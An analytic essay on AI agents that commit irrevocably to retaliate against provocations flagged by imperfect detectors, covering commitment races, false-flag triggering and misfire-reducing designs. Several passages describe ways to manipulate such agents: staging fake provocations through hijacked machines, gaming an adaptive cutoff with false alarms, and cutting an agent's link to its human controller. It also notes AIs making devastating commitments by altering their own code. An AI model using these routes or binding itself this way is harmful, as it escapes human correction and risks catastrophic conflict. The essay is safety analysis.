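In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more believable. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. The surveys described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read an ambiguous Russian warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces.

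They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version President Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, and the members of parliament read both in random order. For the second and third surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz softened the wording by removing a statement that a computer would make the final decision.

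| Effect of automation, compared with human control | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing Russia's red line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

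Automation had at least one of the desired effects in every survey, but not always the same one. It made members of parliament more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have expected the public to forgive them more easily for backing down.

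In the first survey, automation raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch if NATO didn't cross the line by about as much as the chance of a launch if it did. The perceived value of t − f, which the deterrence condition depends on, therefore hardly changed, yet participants became less willing to cross. Members of parliament put the chance of a launch at 39% if NATO crossed and 28% if it didn't for the automated threat, and at 38.5% and 26% for the human one. By their own estimates, holding back would lower the risk by only 11 and 12.5 points respectively. Fear of a catastrophe may have influenced them more than the difference their choice would make.

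Explicit threats, automated or not, also had a drawback for the side making them. In the first survey, they increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, compared with the ambiguous warning. The experiments measured reactions to an imagined crisis in which intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. They can't show how an AI agent like B would react, or whether people would keep believing in a trigger after it had misfired.

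### The race to commit first

A has a reason to adopt its rule before B adopts one of its own. If B first binds itself to breaking in whatever A does, A ends with 7 if it tolerates the break-in and −3 if it cuts the link, so it has no reason to make the threat. If A binds itself first, B behaves and both end with 10. If both bind themselves without knowing the other's decision, B breaks in and A cuts the link, leaving B with 3 and A with −3.

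Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that an agent that chooses purely by expected consequences will give in to a credible commitment it has learned about, so whoever commits first can largely control what the other does. All the agents would benefit from learning more before committing, but each can gain by committing earlier, when it knows less. Kokotajlo adds that an AI system may be able to make devastating commitments more easily than a person, because it could alter its own code.

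*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each bind themselves to punishing bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war. Provocation classifiers could lead to the same outcome even if the two systems agreed on a definition of hostility, because detectors trained on different examples could apply it differently.

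Early commitment also leaves less time for testing. A's developers would have to observe about 840 harmless encounters without a false alarm to be 95% confident that A's false positive rate was below the break-even level of 0.36%. If they feared that B would commit within a month, they might settle for 50 encounters.

It isn't clear how serious these races would be. Kokotajlo presents the argument tentatively. One objection is that any system capable of causing great harm would be wise enough to avoid them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, argued that superintelligent systems could solve the problem, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposed solution might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. Another approach is to use safe Pareto improvements,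 which change how a conflict would play out so that no side ends up worse off.

### Provocation by a third party

A's threat also gives C an opportunity, if C would benefit from a break between A and B. C could cause a misfire on purpose by taking over one of B's machines and using it to send A a large volume of meaningless data through services that B rarely uses. The data would do no damage, but both measurements in the logistic formula would be high, so A would cut the link.

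Attackers already impersonate one another. According to American officials cited by Baliga and colleagues, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and used North Korean internet addresses to divert suspicion. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues extended their model to cover such "false-flag" attacks. All else being equal, attackers are most likely to imitate parties that are aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify when they themselves attack.

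In those cases, and in the model, the imitator wants to avoid retaliation for its own attack. C instead wants A to retaliate against B. Schwartz and Horowitz mention a similar danger for automated nuclear systems, which a hostile state or group might hack to start a war between its enemies.

C may find imitating an attack easier than carrying out a real one. It doesn't have to steal or damage anything, and it can keep trying until it succeeds once. If each imitation has a 50% chance of triggering A, three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of ending the link. Improving A's ability to catch real attacks could make the problem worse, because a faithful imitation would also trigger the detector more reliably.

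The possibility of imitation also makes A less able to deter B. Suppose there is a 30% chance that C stages one imitation, and that A's detector flags 95% of both imitations and real attacks. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, B now has about a 29% chance of losing the link even if it doesn't attack. The gain that A can deter falls from 94.9 to about 68.

B might try to exploit this by attacking A and blaming C. Baliga and colleagues cite a similar concern about China, whose reputation encourages others to route attacks through Chinese computers and lets Chinese attackers deny responsibility. A's trigger fires before anyone can offer an excuse, so B gains nothing by blaming C. But B also can't clear its name in time if C is responsible.

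## Which designs reduce misfires, and what does each give up?

B could show that it was innocent if A's rule required a check before the cut. A's rule could include such a check in several ways, but most of them give B or C something new to exploit. Researchers have tested parts of these designs in missile warning, statistics and computer security, but not in an agent with an irrevocable threat, so the conclusions about A are inferences.

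### Independent confirmation

A could retaliate only when two detectors both detect a provocation. If each detector errs once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both err together once in a million. But suppose a shift affects 1% of cases, and in those cases each detector independently misfires half the time. Both then misfire in a quarter of the affected cases, so the joint error rate is about 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. A single detector would err in about 0.6% of all cases, so adding the second reduces misfires by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 1,000.

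Requiring agreement also lets more attacks through. If each detector catches 95% of attacks and their misses are independent, both flag the same attack about 90% of the time. When B stands to lose 100, the largest gain for which A can still deter an attack falls from 94 to 90 in one encounter. Over 100 encounters it rises from 52 to 70, provided the affected cases are scattered at random, because B is less likely to lose the link without having attacked.

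The one-in-400 figure assumes that the detectors' errors are still independent within the shift, which might not be true of language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Here ρ was 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

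Choosing leading models from different companies didn't help much, since they shared errors about as much as three Google models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Small open-weight models shared few errors with the leading ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A weaker check of a different kind might therefore add more information than another strong model, though none of these judges was assessing hostile intent.

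Missile-warning systems combine sensors that rely on different physics so that their errors are more independent. Barrett explains in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that satellites look for the hot gases of a launch, radars look for missiles in flight, and the United States and Russia each look for events that appear on both. According to Forden, officers chose not to respond in three of four nuclear false alarms because satellite evidence was missing. But using two types of sensor can't screen out a fault in the computers that combine their reports, or a real missile launched for a purpose other than attack.

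Combining evidence too early can also remove the protection that separate sensors provide. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese research on merging data from many sensors into a single AI verdict. Merging can make detection faster and less sensitive to noise, but it can also make alarms harder to trace to separate sensors. Richter and Tom think China probably has no strict two-source rule, though they say the evidence is limited.

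A could look for a different kind of evidence, such as whether stored files have changed or whether anyone has used a decoy password that no legitimate program needs. Replacing routers or moving archives shouldn't affect either. Evidence of damage is harder to mistake than a prediction of it, but it arrives later. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* draws a similar distinction between a detonation and a missile track, which is more ambiguous. Requiring confirmation does little about concept drift, because an agreed inspection may set off both detectors. It also lets an attacker avoid retaliation by deceiving or disabling just one of them.

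### Holding back on unfamiliar actions

A could instead withhold retaliation when an action is too unlike its training data. Novelty detectors miss many such actions, but *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of abstaining that comes with a guarantee. The paper starts from the fact that an opponent who finds one error in a fixed classifier can exploit it indefinitely. Its algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier, then searches for others that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on much of a batch of new, unlabelled cases. Rejectron abstains on the cases where they disagree.

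Suppose A's training data consisted only of the ordinary traffic and the known attack from the logistic example. A rule that labels an action hostile whenever b exceeds 0.9a would classify both correctly. It would also label the archive migration harmless, while the original detector labels it hostile. If the batch contained enough migrations, Rejectron would find this disagreement and A would hold back. If the training data were more varied, the alternative rule would misclassify familiar traffic, so Rejectron might have to discard it, and A would then misfire.

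Given enough examples and a true rule simple enough to learn, Rejectron makes few errors on new data and rarely abstains on familiar data. Its abstention rate on new data can exceed its rate on familiar data by as much as the total variation distance between the two sources, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If they don't overlap, Rejectron may abstain on all new data. Goldwasser and colleagues also assume that the correct label for each input stays the same, so their guarantee doesn't cover cases where an agreement makes port scans harmless.

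Abstaining protects B's innocent new habits, but it also protects new attacks. If A never retaliates against unfamiliar actions, its threat deters B only if B would lose more by developing a new attack than it would gain from using it. For example, a break-in worth 3 to B becomes worthwhile once B loses less than 3 by developing a new method. A can reduce this problem by withholding only the irrevocable response and still responding in a milder way.

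### A reversible first step

When A's detector fires, A could suspend the link for a day while it investigates. In the earlier example, an alarm had a 49% chance of being real, a justified cut was worth 5 to A, and a mistaken suspension lost A 0.1. If the investigation establishes whether the alarm is real, suspending first is worth 0.49 × 5 − 0.51 × 0.1, or about 2.4, compared with about 2 for waiting with the link open. The suspension helps with every kind of shift, provided the investigators can see what the detector couldn't, such as the text of an inspection agreement.

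A needs a channel to its investigators that B can't control. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes software that defends a computer without waiting for instructions. In exceptional cases it may have to contact a human controller or enter a fail-safe mode, but sophisticated malware may cut or imitate the connection to that controller early in an attack. If A restores the link whenever it can't reach its investigators, B can escape punishment by blocking contact. If A retaliates whenever it can't reach them, an ordinary outage can cause a misfire. A can avoid both problems by keeping the link suspended until contact returns, but B can then prolong the suspension by continuing to block contact.

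Kott argues against relying on people to intervene while the software is fighting an attack, because events move too fast and people are likely to make things worse. He compares them to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. He thinks people should instead shape the software's behaviour in advance and adjust it later. This is a good argument for making the suspension automatic, but it doesn't show that people would be worse than software at deciding whether to destroy the keys a day later.

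A suspension also gives C an easy way to cause trouble. A would lose as much from a hundred false alarms as from one permanent cut, and B could use the alarms to learn what the detector flags. A could limit the damage by suspending only the service that set off the alarm.

### Commitments that expire or pause

If A's commitment has an end date, A's developers have to retest the detector before renewing the commitment. Monthly renewal would help with gradual changes in B's traffic, but not with a router replacement the day after a test. B can also wait for the commitment to expire and pressure A's operators not to renew it. A can avoid a gap between commitments by letting the old one run until the new one begins, but if the detector fails its test, A has to choose between keeping a threat that depends on an unreliable detector and having no threat.

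A could also pause the commitment whenever monitoring shows that conditions have changed. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a system that calculates how likely each old and new record is to be normal and compares the two sets of probabilities. It then repeatedly shuffles the old and new records together, splits them again and measures the difference. The system reports a shift if the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, because chance is then an unlikely explanation.

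This test needs a batch of records, and A may not survive long enough to collect one. If the test takes 20 encounters to detect the change and the detector flags 5% of the new harmless behaviour, A has a 64% chance of misfiring first. To prevent that, the trigger would have to wait for the test. The test also misses concept drift when the traffic looks the same.

Mousavipour and colleagues then retrain the detector on its own labels and report better F1 scores than systems that rely on human labels. A should be more cautious, because if the detector has misclassified B's new backups as attacks, retraining on those labels could reinforce the mistake.

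The simplest response to a detected shift is to stop trusting the detector altogether. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a theoretical counterpart, in which an algorithm may reject an entire new source of data instead of abstaining case by case. If A does this, B could disable the threat by changing its own traffic and then break in. B therefore has a reason to cause a shift unless A restricts the link while the commitment is paused, for example by accepting backups but refusing any request to read files. That restriction also hinders an innocent B every time it upgrades its network.

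### Advance notice

B could tell A about unusual activity before it begins. For an archive migration, the notice might give the time, volume and destination, and A's trigger would take it into account. Notices can help with new harmless behaviour and with concept drift, because they can record what an agreement permits. But they have to reach the trigger itself. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

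Suppose B announces 90% of the harmless activity that would set off an alarm, attackers falsely announce 30% of their attacks as harmless activity, and notices are otherwise unrelated to the detector's errors. If an alarm has a 49% chance of being real, that chance falls to 24% with a matching notice and rises to 87% without one. With a threshold of 67%, A would retaliate only against unannounced activity. If attackers learned to send false notices for 90% of their attacks, A would learn nothing from the notices.

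A should therefore treat a notice as permission only for the act it describes. An announced transfer of B's own archives wouldn't excuse B for opening A's files. A notice also gives A time to copy its important data elsewhere. But B can't announce an emergency in advance, so its recovery from a power failure would look more suspicious than if notices didn't exist.

### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction can limit how often a detector flags harmless actions, whatever mistakes the underlying model makes. Applied to alarms, it compares each new score with the scores of harmless examples that developers kept out of training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula for the resulting p-value:

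p = (number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (number of held-out scores + 1)

If A has 999 held-out encounters and four of them score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A rule that flags an encounter whenever p is at most 1% will flag a harmless encounter with a probability of at most 1%.

This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new harmless encounter and the held-out ones were equally likely to come in any order. The guarantee concerns only harmless actions, so a change in the base rate doesn't break it. But a change in B's harmless behaviour does, and if B's new backups all score higher than the old ones, A will flag them all.

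Even without a shift, the guarantee requires a lot of data. With n held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). To keep the total risk of a misfire below 1% over 100 harmless encounters, A could use a cutoff of 0.01%, but it would then need at least 9,999 harmless examples to flag anything at all. The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of held-out examples, and A has only one set, which might be unrepresentative. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops a version with guarantees for the particular data a developer has.

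Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe a way to control the share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what A needs. The standard procedure examines a batch of p-values before deciding which cases to flag, but an agent that cuts the link at the first alarm can't wait for a batch. Versions that decide case by case usually detect less.

When only the proportions of different harmless behaviours change, developers can correct for the shift by weighting the held-out examples. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each one by the likelihood ratio, which is how common such an input is now divided by how common it was before. Suppose bulk transfers have grown from 1% of B's harmless encounters to 10%. Each bulk transfer then gets a weight of 10, and everything else gets a weight of about 0.91. If nine of A's 999 examples are bulk transfers and they have the nine highest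 scores, a new bulk transfer that scores below four of them has an unweighted p-value of 0.5%. Its weighted p-value is (4 × 10 + 10) / (9 × 10 + 990 × 0.91 + 10), or about 5%, so A no longer flags it.

This works if the meaning of each input hasn't changed and the ratio is accurate. Developers can estimate the ratio from unlabelled traffic, and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves bounds on the error rate that depend on how far off the estimate is. For behaviour that has never occurred before, the ratio has no finite value. As the new encounter's weight grows, its p-value approaches 1, so A in effect abstains. B could also manipulate the estimate by gradually making attack-like traffic common before attacking.

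Lawal and colleagues describe another result, which bounds how much a shift can weaken the guarantee when nobody can specify the shift exactly. The bound depends on the distance between the old and new data, which A would seldom know in advance.

**Adjusting the cutoff.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method updates its permitted error level after every case:

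new level = old level + γ × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 if the last case was a mistake and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method adjusts. In a test on stock-market volatility, a fixed method failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target.

The guarantee covers the long run. After T cases, the average error rate is within about 1/(γT) of the target if the starting level is low. At γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, A would need about 20,000 harmless encounters for the guarantee to put its false positive rate within one percentage point of the target. It doesn't help in judging a single retaliation. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, but the method still has to learn the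 correct answer after each case, which an agent can't do once it has destroyed the link.

A could use the adaptive method while its only response was a temporary suspension, but B could exploit that too. Suppose A's target and starting cutoff are both 1%. Each false alarm lowers the cutoff by 0.495 percentage points, so B could bring it down to 0.01% by staging two. With 999 held-out examples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1%. Each harmless encounter that A doesn't flag raises the cutoff by only 0.005 points, so A would flag nothing for the next 18 encounters, and B could attack during any of them.

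### Making conflict less costly

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make conflict less destructive when it happens, whereas the designs so far are meant to prevent mistaken retaliation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes them in its 2026 research agenda as changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies. The agents reduce the damage conflict would do but commit to bargain as if that damage were unchanged, and they don't have to agree on what would be fair.

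With a "surrogate goal", for example, B's developers could make B care as much about A destroying some of A's own computing credits as about losing the link. A could then threaten to destroy credits worth 9 instead of cutting a link worth 10 to each side. If B really does care about both equally, the threat deters it as before. If A then misfired, it would lose 9 and B's developers would lose nothing, whereas each side would lose 10 if A cut the link by mistake.

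In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a goal into language models that are now old. In 101 scenarios, someone threatened either to harm the model's user or to burn an equal amount of the threatener's own money (the surrogate threat), and the model was supposed to react to both threats the same way. Instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat and responds to the translation.

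The three-step method had the fewest side effects, but its first step is a classifier, which could misjudge new kinds of threat. During development, some models took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it and gave in to pointless threats. A must also be able to verify that B has the goal. Destroying credits doesn't stop a theft in progress, so a surrogate threat can replace the cut as a punishment but not as a defence.

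Renegotiation is another type of safe Pareto improvement. Each agent keeps its original strategy but adds a clause for conflict. If both have the clause, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. When A's detector fires, A and B might both propose a 30-day suspension instead of a permanent cut. The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't discuss conflicts that begin with a detection error, but renegotiation has an advantage there because both agents prefer the suspension whether or not B attacked, so they can agree to it without first establishing the facts.

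However, a guilty B also prefers the suspension. If B loses 3 from 30 days without the link, and A's detector catches 95% of attacks, B's expected loss from a break-in is 2.85, which is less than the 3 it gains. B will therefore break in, although the original threat would have deterred it. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises a similar risk of moral hazard, in which agents demand more because they expect a milder conflict. It proposes that agents take part only if the other side's demands are what they would have been without the agreement.

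*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that submit computer programs able to read one another's code. Under certain assumptions, each agent has its own reasons to accept renegotiation. One assumption is that agents can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances. Such verification would be hard if the programs contained learned detectors, since one agent would have to work out how another's detector would react to untested situations.

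A's original rule allows no renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns about hasty commitments of this kind, which could make safe Pareto improvements impossible later. Including a renegotiation clause from the start, even one that covers only a few agreed outcomes, would keep them possible.

### Committing to a procedure

Instead of choosing between an automatic cut and a threat it can abandon, A can bind itself to a procedure that nobody can cancel. When the detector fires, A suspends the link, looks for a matching notice, asks B for an explanation and runs an independent check by a fixed deadline. If the check confirms an attack, the permanent cut follows automatically. Otherwise A restores the link. The outcome therefore depends on the check rather than on the detector's score.

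Suppose the detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and the check confirms 90% of the real attacks and 10% of the false alarms. If their errors are independent and B stands to lose 100, the two rules compare like this:

| | Cut on the score | Cut after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that lead to a cut | 95% | 85.5% |
| Harmless encounters that lead to a cut | 1% | 0.1% |
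| Chance of a misfire in 100 harmless encounters | 63% | 9.5% |
| Largest gain deterred, one encounter | 94 | 85 |
| Largest gain deterred, 100 encounters | 35 | 77 |

In the break-in example, the check raises A's expected payoff from 3.7 to about 9, even after counting the loss from occasional suspensions, compared with 7 for making no threat. The procedure also misfires less often under a shift that affects only the detector. If the detector's false positive rate rises to 27%, as XGBoost's did on the Canadian network, the chance of a misfire in ten harmless encounters is 24% with the check and 96% without it. If the same shift makes the check confirm every false alarm, the check no longer prevents any misfires.

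B might not believe that A will go through with it. An investigation gives B a chance to lie, tamper with the evidence or persuade A's operators, who would rather keep the link, to find B innocent. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that agents may avoid revocable commitments because an agent known to back down when demands conflict invites others to demand more. A's procedure has the same weakness if pleading or pressure can change the result.

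But B doesn't have to be certain of a cut. To deter the original break-in, an attack has to raise the chance of a cut by just over 30 percentage points, and under the procedure it raises it by about 85. B would have to expect A's operators to rig the check nearly two thirds of the time before the break-in became worthwhile. For an attack worth 8, a 7% chance of rigging would be enough to make it worthwhile. So the procedure can deter attacks with modest gains even if B has serious doubts about the check, but large gains leave little room for doubt.

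A can make the final step more believable by having software perform it and by fixing in advance what evidence counts. A and B could also rehearse by staging an attack, watching the suspension and the check, and stopping just before the keys are destroyed. This would give B some evidence that the mechanism works. They could run a similar drill with an automatic cut, but it couldn't show B how an innocent party gets the link back.

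US nuclear forces follow a procedure of this kind. Richter and Tom explain that two different sources must confirm incoming missiles before a retaliatory launch. The procedure can deter only if enough of the force survives until the attack is confirmed. Barrett notes that some Russian analysts prefer launching on warning because they doubt that Russia's weapons would survive a first strike. A faces the same limit. If B needed only an hour to disable A's mechanism for cutting the link, a check that took a day would not deter B. A would have to protect the mechanism, or shorten the check and accept more misfires.
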